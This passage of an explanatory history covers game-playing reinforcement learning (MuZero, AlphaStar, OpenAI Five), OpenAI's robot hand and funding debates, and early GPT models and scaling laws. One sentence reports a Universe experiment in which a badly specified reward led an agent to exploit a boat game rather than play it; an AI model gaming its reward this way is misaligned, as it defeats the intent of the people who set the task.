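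When Ms. Pac-Man reaches a junction, MuZero's representation function turns the screen into a hidden state. To evaluate going left, MuZero gives that state and the action "left" to the dynamics function, which might predict a reward of 10 points and produce a new hidden state. The prediction function might value this new state at 200. MuZero discounts future reward by 0.997 per step, so going left is worth 10 + 0.997 × 200 = 209.4. If going right brings no immediate points but leads to a state valued at 215, going right is worth 214.4 and looks better. The search can continue from either new state in the same way, without making any moves in the real game.

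The selection rule is nearly the same as AlphaGo's. Atari scores have no natural maximum, so MuZero rescales values to between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values it has found so far in the tree.

To train the three functions, MuZero takes a stretch of real play and runs its model five steps forward from the start, using the actions it actually took. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with what followed, and the predicted move probabilities with those from the search. Earlier learned models often had to predict the next picture, and used most of their capacity on details that didn't affect the score. MuZero doesn't have to predict the picture, so its hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't affect rewards, values or good moves.

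MuZero worked without the rules only inside its search. During self-play, the real game still ran and supplied the legal moves in the current position and the final result. Within the search, MuZero could consider illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, but it learned from experience that neither was useful.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and was slightly better in Go with a smaller network. Its model of Go also worked well in much longer searches than those used in training. DeepMind trained it with searches of about a tenth of a second, but it still matched AlphaZero, which used a perfect simulator, when both had ten seconds.

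MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041%, where 100% is human level. The best earlier program, R2D2, which did not plan, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it on 42 of the games. A second version of MuZero reached a median of 731% with only 200 million frames per game. It learned more from each frame by searching old positions again with its latest network.

Planning seems to have mattered much less in Atari than in Go. A trained MuZero played well even when it acted on its policy alone, and searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no improvement. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought its Atari model might be less accurate than its Go model. Search did help during training, though. When they trained the same network on *Ms. Pac-Man* without search, using a method like DQN's, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

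MuZero also did not fix DQN's worst weakness. It scored 0 on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where R2D2 averaged 2,061 points, and 0 on *Pitfall*, and it did worse than random play on *Skiing*. A program can't use a learned model to plan for a reward it has never encountered. MuZero was also designed for environments where an action always has the same result, and it couldn't handle hidden information, as in poker.

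### AlphaStar: what a harder game still required

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. Each player sees only what their own units can see. A player can give any of several hundred kinds of order to any group of units, so there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Tree search guided by a learned model was not practical for this game, so DeepMind's AlphaStar used a policy network to choose its actions directly.

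In 2019, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, on the public servers, ranking above 99.8% of rated human players. To reach this level, DeepMind brought back much of what it had just removed from its board-game programs.

AlphaStar first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. That alone put it above 84% of human players. During reinforcement learning, it was then penalized for straying too far from human play. In some games it also received extra reward for following a build order from a human game, meaning the first 20 buildings and units the player made.

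These aids let the program discover strategies that trial and error alone would teach it to avoid. For example, a program that has learned to fight with ground units will use aircraft badly and lose, so it learns not to use them. It would have to take thousands of well-chosen actions in a row to discover that aircraft can win. In a smaller test on one map, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while a version with no human data reached 149. The game's own "very easy" computer opponent scored 418.

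In StarCraft, strategy A can beat B, and B can beat C, while C beats A. A program that only plays its latest self can cycle through such strategies forever. DeepMind therefore trained twelve agents together in a league and kept old copies as opponents, almost 900 in all. Three of the twelve were the players it wanted to produce, three trained only to find weaknesses in those players, and six looked for strategies that nothing in the league could beat. People designed these roles and chose how often agents in different roles played each other.

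Because a computer can issue commands faster than a person, DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 22 distinct actions every five seconds. AlphaStar also viewed the map through a movable camera, as a person does. However, the game gave it a list of visible units and their attributes instead of an image, which is an easier starting point than the pixels DQN received.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), described the result as the first time an AI had reached the top league of a popular esport without any game restrictions. The claim holds for the rules of the game, but AlphaStar played only four maps. The game's publisher had changed the set of maps in use a few weeks before testing, and DeepMind kept to the four it had trained for rather than retrain. The three finished agents were also separate networks, one for each "race" a player can choose. Because AlphaStar played anonymously,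 the test couldn't measure how it would do against people who had time to study it.

### What stayed narrow

DeepMind had removed a remarkable amount of knowledge from its board-game programs, but every new game still meant a new training run:

| System | What DeepMind supplied | Training time | Training hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Rules, human games, hand-designed inputs | Several months (AlphaGo Lee) | 50 GPUs for a week, for the first version's value network alone |
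| AlphaGo Zero | Rules, symmetries of the board | 40 days for the strongest version | 64 GPUs to update the network, plus chips for self-play |
| AlphaZero | Rules | 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi, 34 for Go | 5,064 TPUs |
| MuZero | Legal moves in the current position | 12 hours per Atari game | 1,016 TPUs per board game, 40 per Atari game |
| AlphaStar | Human games, extra rewards, the league | 44 days | 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents |

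The TPUs come from different generations, so the counts aren't directly comparable. MuZero's results came from 60 separate networks, one for each of 57 Atari games and three board games.

These methods also needed a huge amount of play. The main version of MuZero used 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of play at normal speed. A computer can generate that in half a day by running many copies of a game at once. Learning a model was meant to make planning possible without a perfect simulator, and Schrittwieser and colleagues named robotics, industrial control and intelligent assistants as intended uses. But MuZero learned its model from games that were themselves perfect simulators, which never wore out and could be restarted at any time.

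The score is even harder to replace. Each of these systems depended on a clear result that a computer could read automatically and that matched exactly what the player wanted. Some valuable problems outside games also have such a result. In formal mathematics, for example, software can check a proof, and DeepMind later used AlphaZero's methods there in AlphaProof. Most work can't be scored this way. A lawyer drafting a contract has no automatic measure of whether a clause has improved, and the client can't try the contract millions of times to see how it turns out.

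## 2016–2019: OpenAI's Dota 2 players and robot hand

OpenAI began by building tools for other researchers. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung et al., 2016) described a collection of reinforcement learning tasks that all use the same few commands. A program calls "reset" to start a task and get its first observation. It then calls "step" with an action to get a new observation, a reward, and a signal for whether the task is over. The tasks included playing Atari games, playing Go against an existing program, controlling simulated robots, and adding numbers with many digits.

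Gym became the de facto standard for research in deep reinforcement learning, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on its successor. But OpenAI lost interest in Gym, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 the company handed it to the volunteers behind the Farama Foundation.

Gym made it easier to test general algorithms, but it did little to produce a single agent that could do many tasks. Its tasks had different inputs and outputs, and Brockman and colleagues expected an agent to learn each one from scratch, leaving transfer between tasks for later.

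### Universe: one agent for every program

OpenAI attempted that next step in December 2016 with *Universe*, which let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Because nearly every program can be used this way, a single agent could in principle play a racing game and then fill in a web form without anyone modifying either program. The first release had more than 1,000 environments.

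OpenAI's goal for Universe was "a single AI agent that can flexibly apply its past experience" to unfamiliar environments, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI teaches artificial intelligence with Universe software*. Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the main product would be general-purpose algorithms, which could then work in robotics and language too. On launch day, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that the contest in AI was now about environments and computation rather than static datasets (Clark, 2016). However, OpenAI's GPT models would soon learn mostly from static datasets.

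Universe stalled within months. OpenAI's notice retiring it names a replacement but gives no reason. The design had several obvious problems, though:

- Only a few hundred environments had a reward. In the others an agent could click and type, but it had no way to learn whether it was doing well.
- Everything ran in real time, and the program carried on while the agent was computing its next action. An hour of practice took an hour, while the Atari software could run up to 100 times faster than normal play.
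- The agent started out knowing nothing about what was on the screen. On a web form that needs several correct clicks in a row, it had the same trouble as DQN in *Montezuma's Revenge*, because random actions almost never reach a reward.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, worked on a Universe agent for web pages. In October 2025 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this work had been "extremely early", and that the field's years of reinforcement learning on games were "a bit of a misstep". According to *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy*, a summary of the interview by ishankhire (2026), he argued that rewards were too sparse and that an agent first needed the representations of the world that language-model pretraining later supplied. His explanation was made in hindsight, but it fits the design of Universe well.

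Even when a program had a score, an agent could learn the wrong behavior. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a Universe experiment in which a badly specified reward led an agent to exploit a boat game instead of playing it as intended.

OpenAI replaced Universe with *Gym Retro*, which covered about 1,000 classic video games but no web pages or office programs. It calculated rewards from values in each game's memory. With Universe, OpenAI had wanted to build one agent for a thousand programs. Brockman recalls in *How I became a machine learning practitioner* that work on an agent for a single game, Dota, began as Universe was winding down.

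### What an agent has to do in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base and try to destroy the other team's. Every player controls a "hero" with its own abilities and collects gold to buy items that make the hero stronger. A team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the system that played the full team game. A game lasts about 45 minutes at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so it made about 20,000 decisions in each one, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

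At each decision, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 numbers from the game, such as the health and position of every visible unit. OpenAI didn't use the screen image because drawing it for every training game would have multiplied the computing power needed, and because the team wanted to study strategy rather than vision. Human players could find nearly all the same information, but they had to move around the map and click on things, while OpenAI Five received everything at once.

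The network first chose a type of action, such as moving, attacking or casting a particular spell. It then chose which of up to 189 units to target, which of 81 nearby points to aim at, and how many frames to wait. Many combinations made no sense at a given moment, but in the games against the world champions a hero still had between 8,000 and 80,000 available actions on average, depending on the hero.

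The network had 159 million weights, most of them in an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of network that carries a set of numbers forward from one step to the next. It needed this memory to keep track of enemies after they moved out of sight. Five copies of the network played the five heroes. They had the same weights and nearly the same inputs, but each had its own memory and an extra input that identified its hero.

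### How OpenAI Five learned

OpenAI Five learned by *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which adjusts a policy directly, and used no tree search. Its network produced a probability for each action and a value, which estimated the reward still to come. Suppose the value was 3.0 when a hero attacked, and the rewards that followed plus the value estimate a little later came to 3.8. The attack went 0.8 better than expected, and this difference is called the *advantage*, A. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely.

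One lucky fight shouldn't change the policy much, so PPO limits the size of each adjustment. For each action it maximizes

min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps r within the given limits. With ε = 0.2, a common setting, an attack that had a probability of 10% earns no further credit once it reaches 12%.

OpenAI Five needed a constant supply of new games because it learned with PPO, and an advantage measured under an old policy may be wrong for the current one. DQN, by contrast, could reuse its last million frames. At first, OpenAI's machines sent in data only after finishing a whole game, by which time it could be hours old, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. In the final system, they sent data after about every 30 seconds of play. In tests early in training, using each piece of data two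 or three times could halve the speed of learning.

The network trained through self-play. In 80% of games it played its current version, and in the other 20% it played an older one, so that it would still be able to beat strategies it had stopped using. Unlike AlphaStar, it never imitated human games. OpenAI used human data only to vary the items that heroes bought during training.

Instead, OpenAI put human knowledge into the reward. A win or a loss is very little feedback for 20,000 decisions, so team members who knew the game listed events that players generally consider good or bad. Winning was worth 5 points to each hero, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks was worth 6. Dying cost a hero 1 point, and each unit of gold earned 0.006. A thousand gold was therefore worth more than winning the game, before three adjustments:

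- The system subtracted the other team's average reward, so that only doing better than the opponent counted.
- Heroes earn far more late in a game, so it multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes played. After half an hour, a thousand gold was worth about 1.3 points.
- A setting called "team spirit", τ, controlled how much the heroes shared. Each received (1 − τ) times its own reward plus τ times the team's average. If one hero earned 1 point and the others nothing, then with τ = 0.5 it kept 0.6 and the others got 0.1 each.

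OpenAI started with a low τ to make it clearer which hero had done something useful, and later raised it to 1. The team also tried a small run that rewarded only winning and losing. To their surprise, the system trained this way learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though it needed far more practice. The detailed reward sped up learning but was an imperfect guide to winning. While fixing a bug, a team member found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. Berner and colleagues thought training had not found this improvement because the detailed reward stayed about the same.

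Szymon Sidor, a member of OpenAI's Dota team, said in Y Combinator's podcast *Building Dota Bots That Beat Pros* that most of the work was engineering, and that scaling up algorithms the team already had was usually the fastest way to improve.

### Ten months of training, with changes along the way

OpenAI Five trained from June 2018 to April 2019. During that time, Dota 2's publisher released new versions of the game, and OpenAI kept adding inputs, actions and heroes. Each change could make the old network unusable, and retraining from scratch about every two weeks would have been far too expensive.

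The team therefore developed "surgery", a way of changing the network without losing its skill. To add units to a layer, for example, they gave the new units random incoming weights but set their outgoing weights to zero. The enlarged network then produced exactly the same outputs as before, and further training could gradually put the new units to use. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, including one that moved OpenAI Five to a new version of the game eight days before its match with the world champions.

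After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final setup. Training took two months and about a fifth of the compute used for OpenAI Five, and Rerun won over 98% of its games against the older agent. Surgery seems to have kept OpenAI Five from reaching the level that a fresh network could. But OpenAI could train Rerun only because it had worked out the final setup during the original ten-month run.

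By the time of the match, training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7 × 10^22 calculations. That is roughly a fifth of what GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take. The total includes only calculations on the chips that updated the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Choosing moves and running the games each cost about as much.

At its largest, the system used 1,536 GPUs to update the network and learned from almost 3 million time steps at once. Adding hardware sped up learning, but less than proportionally. In early training, eight times as much data per update made learning only about 2.5 times as fast.

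### The matches, and the limits on them

In August 2017 an earlier OpenAI program beat top players at one-against-one Dota 2. A year later, OpenAI Five lost both its games against professionals at Dota's world championship. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and became the first AI system to defeat the world champions of an esport.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, because a team facing an opponent for the first time may lose out of surprise. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues counted as wins the 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some for technical or personal reasons. It won 99.0% of the games that were played to the end. Of the 3,193 teams that played, 29 beat it.

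This is stronger evidence of robustness than DeepMind had for AlphaStar, whose opponents didn't know what they were playing. But OpenAI Five played a reduced version of Dota 2:

- It knew 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and both teams had to choose from those.
- OpenAI removed the items that let one player control several units at once.
- Hand-written rules decided which items to buy, which abilities to improve, and how to use the courier that delivers items.

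The small pool of heroes may not have been a fundamental limit. In early training, an agent trained on 80 heroes learned only about 20% more slowly than one trained on 17. Berner and colleagues warned that the gap could grow later in training, and nobody trained the 80-hero version to the end.

OpenAI Five's reaction time was about 217 milliseconds, close to a typical human's 250, so superhuman reflexes probably don't explain much of the result.

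Berner and colleagues thought their methods could solve any continuous game between two opposing teams, as long as a computer could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Many games meet those conditions, but few other tasks do. Nothing in the work suggested that the trained network could do anything besides play Dota 2.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's Dota 2 training system carried over to a very different problem. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same software and the same algorithm, PPO, to train a five-fingered robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube.

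An ordinary program calculated the sequence of moves that would solve the puzzle, and the trained network had to make the hand carry them out without dropping the cube. Each step was either a *rotation*, which turned the top face by 90 degrees, or a *flip*, which brought a different face to the top. During training, the network earned 5 points for each completed step, lost 20 for dropping the cube, and earned further reward for getting closer to the next goal.

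All the practice took place in simulation, where dropping the cube did no damage. It added up to about 13,000 years, compared with about 40,000 for OpenAI Five. But no simulation fully matches the friction, stretching tendons and delays of a real hand, so a policy can rely on details that are true only in the simulator.

OpenAI's solution was to train in many slightly different simulators, so that the real world would be just one more variation. In earlier work with a plain block, researchers had chosen the amount of variation by hand. For the cube they used *automatic domain randomization*, which works like this:

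1. Start with a single simulated world, based on measurements of the real hand.
2. Pick one property, such as the size of the cube, and set it to the edge of its current range. Vary everything else at random.
3. Run the policy there repeatedly and average its results.
4. If it does well enough, widen the range at that edge. If it does badly, narrow the range.
5. Keep training on worlds drawn from the current ranges, and repeat.

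By the end, the simulated cube's width varied from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, its mass from 36 to 158 grams, and gravity from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8).

No fixed set of movements works well in all these worlds. The policy had an LSTM memory, and Akkaya and colleagues argued that it learned to identify which world it was in and adjust. Their tests support this. In simulation, the time per flip fell from about 5.6 seconds to about 4 during a trial, and rose again when the researchers wiped the memory. A separate small network could also use the memory to predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

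The vision system, which estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras, also needed varied training. Without randomization, its estimate of orientation was off by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. Randomization reduced the error on real images to about 8 degrees.

For the main test the hand had to complete 43 steps, including 26 rotations, which is as many as any scrambled cube can require. OpenAI gave each policy ten attempts on the real hand:

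| Training | How the system tracked the faces | Average steps completed | Reached half the sequence | Completed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation chosen by hand, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic variation, several months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy | Cameras | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

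The 20% success rate comes from two successes in ten attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Those successes also relied on a cube with electronics inside. Using cameras alone, the hand never finished the sequence, even though OpenAI had cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the faces easier to track.

The main achievement was that a policy trained in simulation worked on a real hand. It kept working, at least for several steps, when researchers put a rubber glove on the hand, tied fingers together or poked the cube with a toy giraffe. But the simulated and real versions involved the same task, and the hand would have needed new training to pick up a cup. OpenAI had also used months of computing to train a skill that failed most of the time. The company later closed its robotics team. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, said in VentureBeat's *OpenAI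 disbands its robotics research team* that they had once expected to go very far with self-generated data and reinforcement learning.

### How Dota changed OpenAI's view of money

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because "key ideas" were missing. He wrote that powerful ideas came from top people and that large clusters of computers were less important. The lab's spending worries at the time fit this view. In emails from that month in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation by a reader, Brockman and Musk discuss how much to pay researchers whom Google and Facebook also wanted. In September, Altman relayed terms from Microsoft for $60 million of computing for $10 million.

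By the summer of 2017, Sutskever's emphasis had shifted to running big experiments quickly. In a 12 June email, which OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk, he wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to do this. Each experiment on one-against-one Dota already used more than 1,000 processor cores, even with a tiny network, and the five-player game would need experiments at least ten times larger. He wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

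In the same email, Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI". He argued that the challenge grows as the agent improves, so there is no upper limit to how smart it can become. He also argued that a game with simple rules can have an immensely complex best strategy, so a lab gets "something out of nothing".

This argument explains why a game-playing agent keeps improving, but not why it should become good at anything else. Sutskever knew about this gap. The June email described work on learning new games rapidly, which had been Universe's aim, as "not where we want to be". On 12 July he listed ideas still missing for AGI, including how to use knowledge of one thing to learn another. He expected researchers to find these ideas, given fast enough hardware.

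In that July email, Sutskever wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for up to $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he had "reason to believe" that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware. He also forecast that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years. The robot hand's results came out more than two years later, so he had greatly overestimated what the money would achieve in robotics.

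On 11 August 2017, OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 program beat top players at the game's world championship. Musk wrote that night, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event."

After the Dota win, OpenAI's next step was to create a company that could raise money from investors. Altman and Sutskever both described the win as a turning point when they testified in 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Could anything but profit steer AI?* that Altman said Musk began pushing for far more capital immediately after the win, and that Sutskever dated the discussion of a for-profit company to the same victory.

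The messages from 2017 show that this discussion began earlier. On 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure, and said that he and Sutskever agreed. Eight days later, Brockman proposed a for-profit company for research and hardware, starting in 2018. The win probably made the plan urgent and easier to argue for, but the growing cost of the experiments was already a reason for it. Competition with Google was an even older concern. In November 2015, before OpenAI's launch, Musk warned that announcing only $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending.

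The founders could not agree on who would control the new company. In OpenAI's account, Musk demanded majority ownership and the chief executive job, and later wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla. He left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote to his former colleagues, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," and said that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough.

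In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by the non-profit. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July.

OpenAI published the emails on its page *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to answer Musk's claim that the company had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it selected and redacted them itself. They are good evidence of what the founders were writing in 2017, but a selection made for a lawsuit can't show how much other motives, including personal profit, mattered. The trial didn't settle that either, because in May 2026 the jury found only that Musk had sued too late.

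Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at his company had been very skeptical of OpenAI's claims. He recalled OpenAI saying that its systems would become far more powerful with more computing power and data. The claim about data fits the language models OpenAI was already training better than it fits Dota, because self-play generates its own data.

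## 2017–2020: How OpenAI came to bet on language models

In June 2017, when Sutskever called self-play a key path to AGI, he had just published a small text experiment that used four graphics chips to train a model for a month on a large collection of Amazon reviews. OpenAI's GPT models grew out of that line of work, but the company didn't give up on robots until more than three years later, after several larger results.

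### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM solely to predict the next character in a dataset of 82 million product reviews. Its memory consisted of 4,096 numbers, which it updated after each character.

The team tested whether those numbers would help with a different task, judging whether a review is positive or negative. They left the network unchanged and used sentences that people had labelled to fit a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, this method was right 91.8% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the previous best, a combination of 30 models. It needed only 232 labelled sentences to match that combination, which had trained on 6,920.

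The formula used surprisingly few of the 4,096 numbers, and one of them held nearly all the information about sentiment. On another set of film reviews, that number alone gave 92.3% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for all 4,096. When the team had the network write reviews, it mostly wrote praise if that number was fixed at a positive value and complaints if it was fixed at a negative one.

Nobody had trained the network to detect sentiment. It probably learned to because sentiment helps predict what comes next. A review that starts with a complaint, for example, is more likely to continue with "disappointed" than with "delighted". Radford and colleagues suggested this explanation but considered the question open.

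Methods that learned from unlabelled text had usually performed worse than methods trained directly on a task. The new result suggested that a big enough network, given enough text, could learn through prediction alone something people would otherwise have to teach it. OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) described the team as "very surprised" and proposed that the effect was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict what comes next.

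That was a big claim to base on one network and one concept, and some of the paper's results counted against it. On reviews of businesses, the method hardly improved after the first few labelled examples, and a simple word-counting method did slightly better when given plenty of labels. Radford's method also did badly at judging how similar two image captions were, presumably because product reviews contain few sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish." Radford and colleagues proposed larger networks and a wider mix of text, which is roughly what OpenAI tried next.

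### The transformer

An LSTM can't process the hundredth word of a passage until it has finished the ninety-ninth, which limits how much adding chips can speed it up. It also has to compress everything it may need later into a fixed number of values.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the *transformer*, a network without either restriction. It uses *attention*, which lets each word draw information directly from other words. Most of the team worked at Google, and they tested the transformer mainly on translation.

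Take the sentence "The ball was flat, so the dog ignored it." For every word, the network calculates three lists of numbers: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To process "it", the network does the following:

1. Compare the query of "it" with the key of each word, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. This gives each word a score.
2. Turn the scores s into weights that add up to 1, using weight = e^s / (sum of e^s over all the words).
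3. Average the words' values using those weights, and add the result to the network's representation of "it".

If "ball" scores 2, "flat" scores 1 and "dog" scores 0, and we ignore the other words, the weights are 67%, 24% and 9%, so "it" takes most of its new information from "ball". Training determines how the network calculates queries, keys and values, so nobody has to write rules about pronouns. The network repeats the process in many layers. In the GPT models, a word can draw only on itself and the words before it, since the task is to predict the next one.

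During training the whole text is already available, so the chips running a transformer can work on every position at once. Vaswani and colleagues' network beat the previous best English-to-German translation systems while taking much less time to train. Transformers also made better use of context. In later tests at OpenAI, LSTMs predicted the early words of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later words, where there was more context to use.

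### GPT-1: one pretrained network, many fine-tuned copies

In 2018, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues combined the two ideas in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They pretrained a transformer with 117 million *parameters* (another name for weights) to predict the next word in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it on one language task at a time, such as answering school exam questions or deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

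Earlier systems often needed a specially designed network for each task. With GPT-1, OpenAI instead rewrote each task as text. For a multiple-choice question, it joined the passage and question to each possible answer in turn, and the network scored each version. Each task required adding only a small output layer and a few marker symbols.

GPT-1 beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks, often against networks built for the task. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it gained 8.9 percentage points. The team also measured how much each ingredient mattered, using the average score on eight tests:

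| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | 74.7 |
| Pretrained LSTM | 69.1 |
| Transformer without pretraining | 59.9 |

Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of network. It also transferred further than the sentiment paper had suggested. That paper had called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books, many of them romance and fantasy, to capture the exact sentiment of a review. GPT-1 learned from books of that kind and, after fine-tuning, scored 91.3% on the same film-review sentences, nearly matching the network trained on reviews.

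GPT-1 was still not strictly a generalist. Fine-tuning changed its weights, so twelve tasks required twelve different networks, all starting from the same pretrained weights. This shared starting point greatly reduced the training needed for each task compared with DQN, which started from random weights for every game.

The paper also included a side experiment without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the team added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the network gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This and similar methods worked steadily better as pretraining went on, which suggested that the network was learning to do the tasks as it learned to predict text.

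### GPT-2: tasks without task-specific training

OpenAI built its next model around that side experiment. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described existing AI systems as "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". They blamed this narrowness on the habit of training each system on a single task with a single kind of data.

A model built for one task learns p(output | input), the probability of each output given an input. A general-purpose model needs p(output | input, task), because the same English sentence might need translating, summarising or correcting. Radford and colleagues pointed out that the task, input and output can all be written as text. For example, a text can contain an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version, and a model that predicts the French version well is translating.

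The web already has many such texts. In one example from the training data, a perfume expert complains about the word "perfume" and adds that it sounds better in French, as "parfum". A model has to know some French to predict "parfum", so training on the sentence gives it practice in translation, even though the sentence wasn't written for that purpose.

To get varied text of reasonable quality, the team collected web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with at least three points from other users. This produced 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. The largest model, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as GPT-1.

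Without training on any of the test sets, GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests of predicting text. On questions about a passage, it scored 55 on a 100-point scale and did as well as or better than three of four systems that had used over 127,000 training examples. Size clearly mattered. One test, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage that makes sense only with a lot of context, and accuracy rose with every increase in parameters:

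| Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| 117 million | 46.0% |
| 345 million | 55.5% |
| 762 million | 60.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 63.2% |

Even the largest GPT-2 model hadn't learned everything it could from its training text, which suggested that a bigger one would do better. But GPT-2 wasn't good enough to be useful for most of the tasks it was tested on. It answered only about 4% of questions correctly on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and it translated badly.

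People's reactions to GPT-2 depended partly on temperament. Dario Amodei, who worked on it and later co-founded Anthropic, recalled in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that some people saw only a bot with terrible translations. His group saw a system that had learned what translation was from a few examples, and thought that scaling it up "just absolutely has to work". By the time he said this, Amodei was running a company built on that belief, so he had good reason to remember being confident. But OpenAI did make a more cautious version of the argument at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) argued that tasks such as translation are a subset of predicting text in general, so performance should keep improving with more computing power and data. It also listed likely uses, including writing assistants and better dialogue systems.

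### A formula for the value of size

Eleven months later, OpenAI had measurements to support the hunch. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained many models, ranging from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how well each predicted text it hadn't been trained on.

A language model predicts text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 0 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 100%, 0.69 if it always gave it 50%, and 2.30 if it always gave it 10%.

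When data and training time were not the limit, the loss followed a *power law*:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only store the vocabulary and word positions. Increasing N tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or about 0.84, a 16% drop. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.99 for one with 10 billion. At those losses, the smaller model typically assigns the right token a probability of about 9%, and the larger one about 14%.

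Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, but the scaling law was valuable because it was regular. The trend held across six orders of magnitude in model size and showed no sign of flattening in the largest models, although it must flatten eventually because text can't be predicted perfectly. The network's shape hardly affected the loss. OpenAI could therefore estimate how well a much larger model would perform before paying to train it, whereas it had no comparable formula for the robot hand.

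Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Training takes about 6 calculations per parameter for each token: 2 to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and 4 to work out how to adjust the weights. Total compute is therefore about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. They estimated that a lab with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data.

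DeepMind changed that recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The power law had correctly described the benefits of scale, but the recipe based on it divided compute wrongly between model size and data.

In 2020, nobody could explain why the scaling exponents had the values they did, so OpenAI was extrapolating from an observed pattern. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, gave the first theory that predicts the exponents for real text, and it covers only the case where data is the limit. The law also predicts loss, not how useful a model will be. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that as the average loss falls smoothly, performance on a particular task may improve, stall or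 even get worse. OpenAI could find out whether a lower loss would bring useful abilities only by building the model.

### GPT-3: learning from examples in the prompt

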